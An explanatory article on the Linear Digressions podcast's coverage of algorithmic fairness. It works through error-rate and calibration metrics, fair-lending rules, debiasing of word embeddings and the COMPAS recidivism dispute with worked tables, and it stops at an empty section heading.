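# Katie Malone on algorithmic fairness in the Linear Digressions podcast

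## Who is Katie Malone, and what has Linear Digressions covered on fairness?

Katie Malone is a data scientist, trained as a physicist, who created and hosts the podcast Linear Digressions. Ben Jaffe has co-hosted it for most of its run. The two explain machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and they returned to algorithmic fairness several times between 2016 and 2020. Researchers in that area study whether software that scores or sorts people, such as loan applicants or criminal defendants, treats some groups worse than others, how to measure the difference, and what, if anything, removes it. In June 2020, as protests spread after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, Malone and Jaffe devoted an episode to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending.

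### From particle physics to data science

Malone holds a doctorate in physics from Stanford and worked on searches for the Higgs boson at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, according to O'Reilly's *Katie Malone*, a speaker's biography for a conference in March 2018. She also taught Udacity's online course Intro to Machine Learning. By 2018 she was director of data science at Civis Analytics, which sells data science software and services. Her team advised the firm's consultants and wrote the core machine learning code of its main product.

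A May 2016 episode of Linear Digressions covered the Udacity course's main project, for which Malone combined emails and financial records to look for signs of fraud at Enron, the energy company that collapsed after executives falsified its accounts. The project required merging datasets that nobody had merged before. In 2016 she also worked on a project for the US Vice President's Cancer Moonshot about how data could help fight cancer. According to a May 2017 episode, she was training models at Civis on several terabytes of data at a time. In 2019 she and Michelangelo D'Agostino, another manager of data scientists, wrote a report for O'Reilly on how to run a data science team. The show's 2026 listings name her as creator and host and give no employer.

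Malone has worked as a practitioner and later as a manager, and her career has not included fairness research. In most of the episodes on fairness, she and Jaffe explain other people's studies, as they usually did on any topic. The notes to a September 2017 episode describe the show's usual material as "the cool work being done by other people". Technical claims in these episodes therefore rest mainly on the paper or article under discussion. The hosts add a sense of which results matter to someone who builds models for a living.

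### How the show works, and its long gap

Malone and Jaffe started Linear Digressions in 2014. A typical episode is a conversation about one idea, often one paper. Half of the episodes run about 19 minutes or less. The busiest year was 2016, with 62 episodes. Guests appear occasionally, and the hosts re-released old episodes in holiday weeks.

Malone and Jaffe said goodbye to Linear Digressions listeners in a jointly signed note on 26 July 2020, after watching their side project grow for more than five years. The show returned in February 2026 with episodes on how generative AI affects critical thinking and how developers use human preferences to train chatbots. Large language models, the systems behind such chatbots, have been the main topic since. Jaffe was still a co-host in April 2026. On 30 November, Malone discussed a class of decision-making models with a speaker identified in the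 notes only as Phoebe. The catalogue had reached 335 episodes by then.

### The fairness episodes

Nine episodes deal with discrimination by algorithms or with race and criminal justice. A tenth, on education, raises discrimination as one question among several.

| Date | Episode | Minutes | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2016 | Discriminatory Algorithms | 15 | How algorithms come to discriminate by race, sex or age, and what remedies exist |
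| 5 December 2016 | Attacking Discrimination in Machine Learning | 23 | Common ways to reduce discrimination in decisions such as lending, and a newer proposal from Google |
| 17 April 2017 | Education Analytics | 21 | Predicting which students will drop out, and the risk of discrimination in doing so |
| 18 December 2017 | Debiasing Word Embeddings | 18 | Removing gender stereotypes from the lists of numbers that represent words in software |
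| 7 January 2019 | Facial Recognition, Society, and the Law | 42 | Microsoft's argument for legislation on facial recognition |
| 24 June 2019 | Revisiting Biased Word Embeddings | 18 | Evidence that part of the bias in word embeddings comes from the test used to find it |
| 5 June 2020 | An interstitial word from Ben | 5 | Jaffe's message on algorithmic bias |
| 7 June 2020 | Racism, the criminal justice system, and data science | 31 | COMPAS and its disparate scores for black and white defendants |
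| 15 June 2020 | Criminology and Data Science | 30 | Interview with Zach Drake, a data scientist and doctoral candidate in criminology |
| 13 July 2020 | A Data Science Take on Open Policing Data | 23 | Interview with Todd Hendricks, a data scientist who studied the Stanford Open Policing dataset |

The dates come from podcast directories and can be a day behind the show's own. The facial recognition episode appears a second time in the show's 2019 listing, under 2 December.

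The ten episodes total less than four hours, out of a catalogue of roughly a hundred hours. The hosts made six of them over more than three years, as research caught their attention, and the other four within 38 days in the summer of 2020. Those last four grew out of one another. Drake wrote to the show after hearing the COMPAS episode, and Hendricks answered the hosts' call for data scientists working on race and racism. The podcast ended thirteen days after the Hendricks interview.

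They did not take up fairness again in the first months after the return either. The episodes from February to June 2026 cover language models, the benchmarks that developers use to compare them, and AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The episodes closest to fairness are about misaligned AI and the oversight of agents, where the concern is a system doing something its operators did not want rather than discrimination between groups of people. The five episodes of November 2026 cover chips, the inner workings of language models, and careers in data science.

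### Whose views are they?

The public record of each episode is an audio recording and about a paragraph of description. The page for the Linear Digressions episode *Debiasing Word Embeddings* (2017) is typical. It has 18 minutes and 20 seconds of audio and unsigned show notes, but no transcript.

This makes it hard to attribute a particular opinion to Malone. She sometimes identifies herself as the writer of the notes, as in March 2018, when they described a conference talk "that I (Katie) gave", and in 2019, when she introduced her O'Reilly report the same way. No description of a fairness episode identifies its writer like this, and any pronoun the writer uses is "we". The only item on the list that clearly belongs to one host is Jaffe's five-minute message of 5 June 2020.

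Malone, Jaffe or both may have written the sentence in the COMPAS description that traces the tool's disparities to "the biases in the justice system itself", so it is safest to attribute that view to the show. Listeners can tell the hosts' voices apart in the recordings, but a host who explains an argument may not agree with it. For example, the notes on facial recognition recommend Microsoft's case to listeners who may not "agree with every point they make".

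Malone has also been a guest on other podcasts without Jaffe. According to its notes, Embedded's *252* was mostly about machine learning, mathematics and impostor syndrome. The title of her more recent episode of the Super Data Science podcast is about how AI revived Linear Digressions. Neither the notes nor the title indicates that she made a separate statement on fairness.

### Reading a table of predictions and outcomes

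Most of the disagreements in these episodes are about which fraction to compute. Suppose, for example, a model gives each of 100 defendants a score from 1 to 10, and a court treats anyone with a score of 5 or more as high risk. Two years later, somebody checks which defendants the police have arrested again.

| | Rearrested within two years | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk (score 5 to 10) | 30 | 20 | 50 |
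| Marked as low risk (score 1 to 4) | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The model was right about 70 people, the 30 and the 40. It made two kinds of mistake. It flagged 20 people who stayed clear of arrest, and it passed 10 who did not. Four measures follow from the table:

- The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the outcome: 40 of 100, or 40%. It describes the people and the police, and no change to the model alters it.
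- The false positive rate is the share flagged as high risk among those who do not have the outcome: 20 of 60, or 33%.
- The false negative rate is the share marked as low risk among those who do have the outcome: 10 of 40, or 25%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who do have the outcome: 30 of 50, or 60%.

The false positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both depend on the 20 people the model flagged who were not arrested. These 20 are 33% of the 60 people who were not arrested, which is the false positive rate, and 40% of the 50 people the model flagged, which is 100% minus the positive predictive value. A defendant who is not going to reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate, since it is the chance that the model will label them dangerous anyway. The 40% figure is more useful to a judge looking at a flagged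 defendant, since it is the chance that the flag is wrong.

One weakness of the table is that it records arrests rather than crimes. The 60 include anyone who commits a crime without getting caught, and the 40 include any innocent person whom the police arrest. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, the two will have different base rates even if people behave the same way in both.

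Now move the threshold. The court could keep the same model and the same scores and simply decide to flag fewer people, or more.

| Who counts as high risk | People flagged | Of these, rearrested | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 8 or more | 24 | 18 | 10% | 55% | 75% |
| Score 5 or more | 50 | 30 | 33% | 25% | 60% |
| Score 3 or more | 72 | 36 | 60% | 10% | 50% |

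With the strict threshold of 8, the court wrongly flags only 6 of the 60 people who are not arrested, but it misses 22 of the 40 who are. With the lenient threshold of 3, it misses 4 and wrongly flags 36. Raising the threshold can never raise the false positive rate or lower the false negative rate. Unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly, no threshold brings both rates to zero. The positive predictive value rises with the threshold, as long as people with higher scores are arrested more often. If the court flagged all 100 people, the positive predictive value would be 40%, the same as the base rate, because the scores would play no part in the decision.

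Statistics cannot settle which row is best, because that depends on how bad it is to detain someone who would have done no harm, compared with releasing someone who goes on to do harm. People disagree about this for reasons that have nothing to do with data.

Malone and Jaffe covered the underlying tools in two episodes in early 2017. The first was on the ROC curve, a graph that plots the share of true cases a model catches against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. The three cut-offs above give three points on such a curve: 45% caught at a false positive rate of 10%, 75% at 33%, and 90% at 60%. The hosts re-released this episode on 21 June 2020, two weeks after the one on COMPAS. The second was on calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. Of the 24 people who scored 8 or more, 18 had a new arrest, or 75%. That band would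 be well calibrated if the model's makers had advertised it as a 75% risk, but not if they had advertised 95%. The ROC curve would be the same in either case, because it depends only on the order in which the model ranks people.

To test a model for fairness, an analyst draws up a separate table for each group, such as black and white defendants, and compares a chosen measure between them. Equal positive predictive values are called predictive parity. Calibration within groups is stricter because it requires a given score to correspond to the same observed frequency in every group. An analyst could just as well require equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates.

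## How does discrimination enter a model, and can it be removed?

Discrimination usually enters a model through its training data, according to the notes for *Attacking Discrimination in Machine Learning*, a December 2016 episode of Linear Digressions. The notes use bank loans and school admissions as examples. If people's past decisions or living conditions were unequal, the records contain that inequality, and a model trained on those records repeats it. This can happen "even when everyone is acting with the best of intentions".

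The Linear Digressions episode *Discriminatory Algorithms* (April 2016) promised a discussion of what solutions were "out there (or not)". By December the show was recommending a rule called equality of opportunity, from new work at Google. The notes call the rule "pretty practical and well-aimed".

Moritz Hardt, one of the researchers behind that rule, described how discrimination can also enter a model without a history of prejudice. A model tends to make more mistakes about a group when it has few examples to learn from. In *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning* (2016), Hardt pointed out that a lender's model could flag too many members of a small group as likely defaulters even though they pay their loans back.

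### Why deleting the trait fails

Deleting race or sex from the data before training, though the obvious remedy, can fail to remove discrimination from a model. An invented example shows why. A bank has records on 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The two groups repay equally often, but the bank's loan officers approved 60 of the A applicants and only 30 of the B applicants. The bank now wants a model to take over the officers' work, and it deletes the column listing each applicant's group.

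The data still includes the neighbourhood column. Ninety of the A applicants live in the north of the city and 10 in the south, while the B applicants are split the other way round. The officers ignored addresses, so they approved 57 out of 100 people in the north (54 from A and 3 from B) and 33 out of 100 in the south (6 from A and 27 from B). A crude model that approves anyone from an area where most past applicants succeeded will accept everyone from the north and refuse everyone from the south.

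| | Applicants | Approved by loan officers | Approved by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 60 | 90 |
| Group B | 100 | 30 | 10 |

The gap has grown from 30 percentage points to 80, even though the model was never given anyone's group. Neighbourhood acted as a proxy, an input that carries information about a trait the model is not given. Deleting neighbourhood may not help much, because an employer, a school and a first name can together reveal the same information. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call such inputs "redundant encodings" and reject "fairness through unawareness" because of them.

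Some people still defend ignoring the trait. PAIR's *What-If Tool*, a guide from a Google research group, presents their case through an imaginary expert who would remove gender and its proxies, then apply one standard to everyone. If the lender must be 60% certain that a man will repay, it must be 60% certain about a woman too, even if every approved applicant turns out to be a man. A second imaginary expert replies that past bias in the data can make women look less creditworthy than they are, which would make the same 60% threshold harder for them to meet.

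### Equal shares and separate cut-offs

A lender could instead look only at results and approve the same share of each group, a rule called demographic parity. One fault Hardt and his co-authors find in this rule is that it puts no condition on whom the lender approves. The lender could choose carefully in one group and almost at random in the other, as long as the percentages match. They expect this to happen naturally where the lender has little data on a group.

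The other fault appears when groups really differ in the outcome. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group will repay and 40 of 100 in another, and the bank knows exactly who they are. It would like to lend to just those people, but under demographic parity it can't. If the bank makes 50 loans to each group, it turns away ten people in the first group who would have repaid and lends to ten in the second who will default. Hardt gives the medical example of heart failure, which is much more common in men, so nobody should want a model that predicts it equally often for both sexes.

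A third option is to set a separate threshold for each group, and its effect depends on the lender's goal. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive page by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt that accompanied the research, simulates a bank that earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default. A loan is therefore worth making only if the chance of repayment is above 70%. The bank's customers are divided into a blue group and an orange group, which repay equally often but have different distributions of credit scores. If the bank simply maximises profit, it sets a higher cut-off for blue applicants. With one cut-off for everybody, orange applicants who would repay are less likely to get loans than blue applicants who would repay. Under demographic parity, the blue applicants who would repay are less likely to get them.

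Separate cut-offs also mean that two people with the same score can get different answers because of their group. Lenders might not be allowed to do this. *Big Data and Discrimination*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, points out that anti-discrimination rules often limit how lenders may distinguish between people when they price credit.

### Equality of opportunity

Hardt and colleagues keep the separate cut-offs but aim them at a different target. Among the people who would repay, the same share of each group should get a loan. Write *Y* = 1 for a person who repays, *Ŷ* = 1 for a person the lender approves, and *A* for the group, which is 0 or 1. The rule is then:

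Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = 1) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = 1)

In the example with 60 and 40 future repayers, a bank that approves 45 of the 60 and 30 of the 40 satisfies the rule, since it approves 75% of the future repayers in each group. A bank with perfect foresight also satisfies it, since it approves all 60 and all 40. For a tool that scores defendants, the people who merit the favourable decision are those who will not be rearrested, so the same rule requires equal false positive rates.

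A stricter version, equalised odds, also requires that, among people who will default, the lender wrongly approves the same share in each group.

The lender applies either rule after training, without changing the model. It needs past scores, outcomes and group memberships to draw an ROC curve for each group. For equality of opportunity, it picks a target, say approving 75% of repayers, and finds the cut-off that reaches it in each group. It works out what the mistakes would cost, tries other targets, and keeps the cheapest. Equalised odds is harder because both groups must be at the same point on their curves, and the curves may not cross anywhere useful. If they don't, the lender has to use two cut-offs per group and decide by weighted coin flip whether to approve applicants who fall between them.

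Hardt and his co-authors tested the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected trait. They counted anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months as a defaulter. They assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default, which corresponds to a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime loans.

| Rule | What the lender must equalise across groups | Share of maximum profit kept |
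|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing | 100% |
| Race blind | The cut-off score | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | Approvals among people who would not default | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Approvals among non-defaulters, and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Approvals among all applicants | 69.8% |

Ignoring race costs the lender almost nothing and gives very little protection. Under both the race-blind and maximum-profit rules, black applicants who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than white or Asian ones. Demographic parity reversed the disadvantage. Equality of opportunity removed it by definition, and cost the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity. Equalised odds was expensive because the scores predicted default best for white people, and the rule requires the lender to judge everyone only as accurately as it can judge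 the group whose defaults are hardest to predict.

These percentages do not forecast a real bank's results. Hardt and his co-authors chose to measure default on any account partly because it shows the contrast between their two rules more clearly, whereas the chance of default on a single new loan was only about 2%. The ranking can also change, as in the simulation by Wattenberg and colleagues, where both groups repay equally often and demographic parity is slightly more profitable than equality of opportunity.

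The argument for the rule that I find hardest to dismiss is about incentives.

A lender that only maximises profit may see no point in learning to judge a small group well, and reliable members of that group can be refused loans as a result. Under equality of opportunity, the lender bears the cost of its own uncertainty and can reduce it by collecting better data. However, the rule also makes it easier for minority applicants who will default to get loans. A bad loan hurts the borrower as well as the bank, and the bank's profit doesn't include the harm to the borrower.

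### What the rule takes on trust

A test of equality of opportunity is only as reliable as the record of who deserved the favourable decision. Suppose the bank with the biased loan officers treats their past approvals as that record. A model that copied the officers exactly would approve all 60 "deserving" A applicants and all 30 "deserving" B applicants, so it would pass the test while reproducing their bias. Hardt and colleagues warn that the measured outcome may itself be unreliable or biased, and they ask for scrutiny by people who know the field. Arrest records raise the same problem in criminal justice.

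Repayment is a better record than a loan officer's opinion, but it doesn't exist for applicants who were refused. StatsChat's *Kinds of fairness worth working for* (2017) gives the example of a bank in Auckland that lends to John from Epsom and refuses Hone from Ōtara. The bank will find out whether John pays on time, but never whether Hone would have. It can collect some of the missing data by approving some applicants the model would reject, which costs money.

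Hardt and his co-authors also prove a limit on every test that uses only scores, outcomes and group membership. They construct two cases with identical statistics. In the first, the score draws on something like the languages spoken at an applicant's home, which reveals the applicant's group but gives no further information about repayment. In the second, it draws on something like income, which predicts repayment directly and also differs between groups. Many people would object to the first score and accept the second, but these tests cannot distinguish them, so neither passing nor failing proves whether a score is fair.

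### Gender in word embeddings

The rules so far need a decision and an outcome to check it against, but word embeddings, the subject of the December 2017 and June 2019 episodes, have neither. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, which software learns from the words that appear around that word. Words with similar meanings get similar lists, and the differences between lists can capture relationships. For example, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a list whose nearest word, other than those three, is "queen".

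The same arithmetic also produced "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" in a popular embedding that was built from Google News text and represents each word with 300 numbers. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) reported this in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* and worried about uses such as web search. If an embedding places computing terms closer to male names, a search engine that uses it could rank John's student page above Mary's even when the pages differ only in the name.

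To measure the problem, they had software generate pairs of words that differ in the way "she" differs from "he", and asked ten American crowd-workers to judge each pair. At least half of the workers saw a gender stereotype in 29 of the top 150 pairs, or 19%, among them sewing and carpentry. Their correction has three steps:

1. Find the gender direction. Subtract the numbers for "he" from those for "she", do the same for nine similar pairs, and extract the one direction that accounts for most of the differences.
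2. Neutralise. For every word that should have no gender, such as "nurse", remove the part that lies along this direction. If *w* is the word's list of numbers and *g* the gender direction, the new list is *w* − (*w*·*g*)*g*, rescaled to its old length.
3. Equalise. Adjust pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" until they differ only in gender, so that "babysit" is equally close to both.

Afterwards the crowd-workers saw stereotypes in 6% of the pairs. Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality barely changed, with the largest change from 54.5 to 54.1. The method loses some meaning, since "to grandfather a regulation" has no counterpart with "grandmother". Someone also has to decide which words are properly gendered. Bolukbasi and colleagues started from a list of 218 and acknowledged that the choice was subjective.

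### How much of the bias came from the test?

Linear Digressions returned to the subject in June 2019 because of a flaw in the analogies. According to the show notes, the bias seems to be "at least in part" an artefact of how researchers construct them. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019), the paper behind the episode, explains that the standard code never returns a word from the question, so it cannot complete "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "doctor". Nissim and her co-authors removed this restriction and reran the well-known examples.

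| Analogy to complete | Answer with the question's words barred | Answer with them allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Man is to doctor as woman is to… | gynecologist | doctor |
| He is to doctor as she is to… | nurse | doctor |
| Man is to computer programmer as woman is to… | homemaker | computer programmer |

The right-hand column does not show that the embedding is free of bias. Without the restriction, the standard method mostly returns a word it was given. It also completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "king", and its accuracy on a general test of analogies falls from 74% to 21%. The answers "nurse" and "doctor" are therefore weak evidence of bias or fairness, because the code either bars "doctor" or allows the method to repeat it from the question.

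Other choices by the researcher also affect the results. The formula that Bolukbasi and his co-authors devised still gives "nurse" for the he-and-she question with the restriction lifted. For "man is to doctor as woman is to", it can give "doctors", "nurse", "midwife" or "gynecologist", depending on how many words the researcher includes and how similar the paired words must be. Nissim and colleagues also describe a team that accidentally ran a racial analogy backwards and still found biased answers to report by looking further down the list.

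The correction weakens the famous examples more than the case for bias. Bolukbasi and his co-authors had also measured, without using analogies, where occupations fall between "she" and "he", and these positions had a correlation of 0.51 with crowd-workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job is. Nissim and her co-authors state that embeddings contain human biases. The show's "at least in part" is a fair summary.

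### What survives the correction

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) reported a more serious problem with the 2016 method. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original embedding, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then used an algorithm to sort the corrected versions into two clusters without giving it gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the correction. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 corrected words and used it to predict the original leanings of 4,000 others. It was right 88.88% of the time, compared with 98.25% before the correction and 50% for random guessing.

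The reason is much the same as in the lending example. After the correction, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The gender direction is like the deleted column, and the neighbouring words are proxies for it. Bolukbasi and his co-authors knew of this indirect bias and reported some promising examples of improvement, but did not measure how much remained. Gonen and Goldberg's figures show that the information is still available, but they did not test a hiring system or a search engine, so the figures don't show how often software would use it to anyone's disadvantage.

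Today's large language models represent a word differently in each context, so nobody can correct them by editing one fixed list of numbers per word, and they still contain associations of the same kind. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) asked models from four companies to pair each word in a list with one of two groups, for instance career and family words with "Ben" or "Julia". Unlike the restricted analogies, this test allows an unbiased answer. A score of 1 means every pairing follows the stereotype, and 0 means no overall lean. The average score across 15 stereotypes was 0.488.

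Letting Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 reason before answering cut its score from 0.589 to 0.181. The OpenAI comparison was between two different models, GPT-4.1, which scored 0.413 without reasoning, and o3, which scored 0.130 with it. Reasoning made no significant difference for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Meta's Llama 3.3. The average score probably overstates how biased the models are in general, because Apsel and Jones chose stereotypes that had already produced consistent bias in an earlier study. All of these models now have successors.

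## Was COMPAS unfair to black defendants, and by which measure?

COMPAS was unfair to black defendants if fairness means making mistakes about each group equally often, but roughly fair if it means that a high score corresponds to the same chance of rearrest regardless of race. Both findings come from the same records, and an imperfect predictor cannot meet both standards when police rearrest the two groups at different rates.

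According to the notes for the Linear Digressions episode *Racism, the criminal justice system, and data science* (2020), COMPAS scores black and white defendants differently, in a way that would push judges towards harsher sentences for black people, even though race is not an input. The notes add that how fair the predictions look depends on the metric, and that the disparity is not simply the result of "a tuning parameter being off, or the wrong metric being used". They give no references. The public argument over COMPAS began with a news investigation in May 2016.

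### What ProPublica counted

ProPublica, an American news organisation, explains in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that it used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters kept only the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because the county mainly uses the tool to decide who stays in jail until trial. They matched these people by name and date of birth to criminal records running to 1 April 2016. In a random sample of 400 matches, 3.75% were wrong.

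ProPublica counted defendants as recidivists if they were arrested again within two years for an offence serious enough to lead to a jail booking. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated medium and high together as high risk because, according to Northpointe's guide, both attract more interest from supervision agencies than low scores do. After dropping people with too short a record, the reporters had 7,214 defendants, of whom 3,696 were black and 2,454 white.

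| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Flagged as high risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among people who were not rearrested, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high risk. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely to have been labeled low risk. The choice of cut-off does not explain the gap in false positive rates, which was proportionally larger when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk (16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants).

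ProPublica also found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and the same record of later arrests. This is weaker evidence than the table, because the COMPAS survey has more than 130 questions and ProPublica could adjust for only a handful of factors. The defendants ProPublica compared may have given quite different answers.

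### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, because a judge sees the score and not the outcome, and that error rates were therefore the wrong test. By ProPublica's own counts, COMPAS nearly met Northpointe's standard. Among flagged defendants, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. Among those labeled low-risk, the figures were 35% and 29%. Black defendants were thus more likely to be arrested again than white defendants with the same label, so by Northpointe's test, COMPAS slightly understated their risk.

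Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, plotted the rearrest rate at each of the ten scores and found that COMPAS was well calibrated by race. She took this to imply equal positive predictive values above any cut-off, but Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that it doesn't. If 9s and 10s make up a larger share of one group's flagged members, a larger share of those members will be rearrested, even when each score corresponds to the same rearrest rate in both groups. This may account for some of the difference between the positive predictive values of 63% and 59%.

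COMPAS scores in Broward County were not calibrated between men and women. Fewer than half of the women who scored 7 had a new arrest, compared with more than 60% of the men, and a woman's 7 indicated about the same risk as a man's 5. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which the county did not use. Broward's use of COMPAS was therefore unfair to women by Northpointe's own standard.

### The mistake in ProPublica's data

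ProPublica's two-year follow-up should have excluded anyone assessed after 1 April 2014, because they had less than two years of records. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had removed these people if they had no new arrest but had kept 998 who did. Removing those 998 lowers the overall two-year rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. Northpointe used the same data for its reply and also missed the mistake.

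| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |

The false positive rates don't change, because the correction removes nobody without a new arrest. The false negative rates barely change, because COMPAS had flagged 62% of the 998 recidivists removed and 63% of the others. ProPublica's main finding still holds. Northpointe's is a little weaker, because about half of the flagged white defendants had no new arrest and the gap in positive predictive value grows from four percentage points to six, though that gap still gives black defendants no ground for complaint.

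### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that four numbers in any table of predictions and outcomes are tied together. With *p* for the base rate, FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting flags. Correct flags make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the wrong flags as a share of the group. Dividing that share by 1 − *p*, the share with no new arrest, gives the false positive rate.

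ProPublica's published counts fit the formula, as any correct table must. For black defendants, the three factors are 1.059, 0.588 and 0.720, which multiply to 44.8%. For white defendants, they are 0.649, 0.691 and 0.523, which multiply to 23.5%.

Suppose a tool has the same results for both groups on two of the measures. In each group, 60% of the people it flags will have a new arrest, and it misses 35% of the people who will have one. The groups differ only in their base rates of new arrest, which are ProPublica's 51.4% and 39.4%.

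| Per 1,000 defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 514 | 394 |
| Correct flags (65% of these) | 334 | 256 |
| Wrong flags (two for every three correct) | 223 | 171 |
| No new arrest | 486 | 606 |
| False positive rate | 46% | 28% |

The group with more arrests gets more flags, and therefore more wrong flags, and these fall on fewer people who are not arrested. Using Barenstein's corrected base rates of 43% and 30% lowers both results, to 33% and 19%, but leaves a large gap.

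Equal error rates would have made a COMPAS flag mean different things for black and white defendants. If COMPAS had applied its overall error rates to each group, with 32.35% false positives and 37.40% false negatives, the published base rates imply that a flagged black defendant would have had a 67% chance of a new arrest and a flagged white defendant 56%. A judge who knew this would have had reason to take the flag more seriously for black defendants, which critics of COMPAS did not want.

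### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's formula is about a yes-or-no label. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They ask for three things:

- Calibration within groups, where a score of 30% must also mean that 30% have the outcome.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.
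- Balance for the positive class: people who do have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.

All three can hold together in only two cases. Either the model predicts every outcome perfectly, or the groups have equal base rates.

When two groups have different rates of new arrests, a risk score can satisfy both calibration and the balance conditions only if it predicts perfectly. Let *p* be the share of a group with a new arrest, *x* the average score of people in the group without one, and *y* the average score of those with one. Calibration requires the group's average score to equal *p*, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or *x* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*). With ProPublica's base rates, that gives *x* = 1.06(1 − *y*) for black defendants and *x* = 0.65(1 − *y*) for white defendants. The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups, so both equations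 hold only when *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which is perfect prediction.

Settling for approximate fairness does not help much. If people with a new arrest averaged a score of 60% in both groups, people without one would average 42% if they were black and 26% if they were white. To narrow that gap to one percentage point while keeping the scores calibrated, people with a new arrest would have to average about 98% in both groups. COMPAS is far less accurate than that. ProPublica found that its ten-point score put two defendants in the right order of risk only 66% of the time. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove the general result, that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. This holds for any method of producing the scores, including a judge's own estimates of risk.

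Elzayn and Goldin (2026) show in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* that if a model is calibrated over the whole population, a weighted sum of its miscalibration within groups and its two imbalances equals an "unfairness budget". This budget is the model's mean squared error multiplied by a difference in group shares. In ProPublica's published data, counting only black and white defendants, 66.3% of the people with a new arrest were black, compared with 54.7% of those without one, so the difference is 11.6 percentage points. Halving the squared error would halve the budget. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one measure to another, and in Elzayn and Goldin's experiments many popular interventions did mostly that. However, unfairness towards one group can cancel unfairness towards the other in the sum, and the sum doesn't determine which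 kind of unfairness is preferable.

### The case for equal error rates

People who want equal error rates usually start from the consequences for defendants. Chouldechova assumes that a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty and shows that the average difference in penalty between the groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in error rates. If that label added ten days in jail, black defendants would serve on average 2.1 days more than white defendants among those with no later arrest, and 2.0 days more among those with one. The gap in false positive rates also persists among people charged only with misdemeanours who have similar numbers of previous arrests, so serious criminal records do not fully explain it.

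Malone does not recommend equal error rates in every setting. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, so being flagged there is a benefit. Error rates can also be equal between groups overall but unequal among, for instance, people with no criminal record.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman prefers to compare the numbers of false positives and false negatives, according to *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey by one of the theorem's three authors. Their ratio indicates how a decision-maker weighs wrongful detention against wrongful release. COMPAS made 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among black defendants, and 349 and 461 among white defendants. These figures appear to show a greater willingness to risk jailing harmless people if they were black, but a single cut-off can produce this pattern without anyone intending it, because more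 black defendants had high scores.

### The case for calibration

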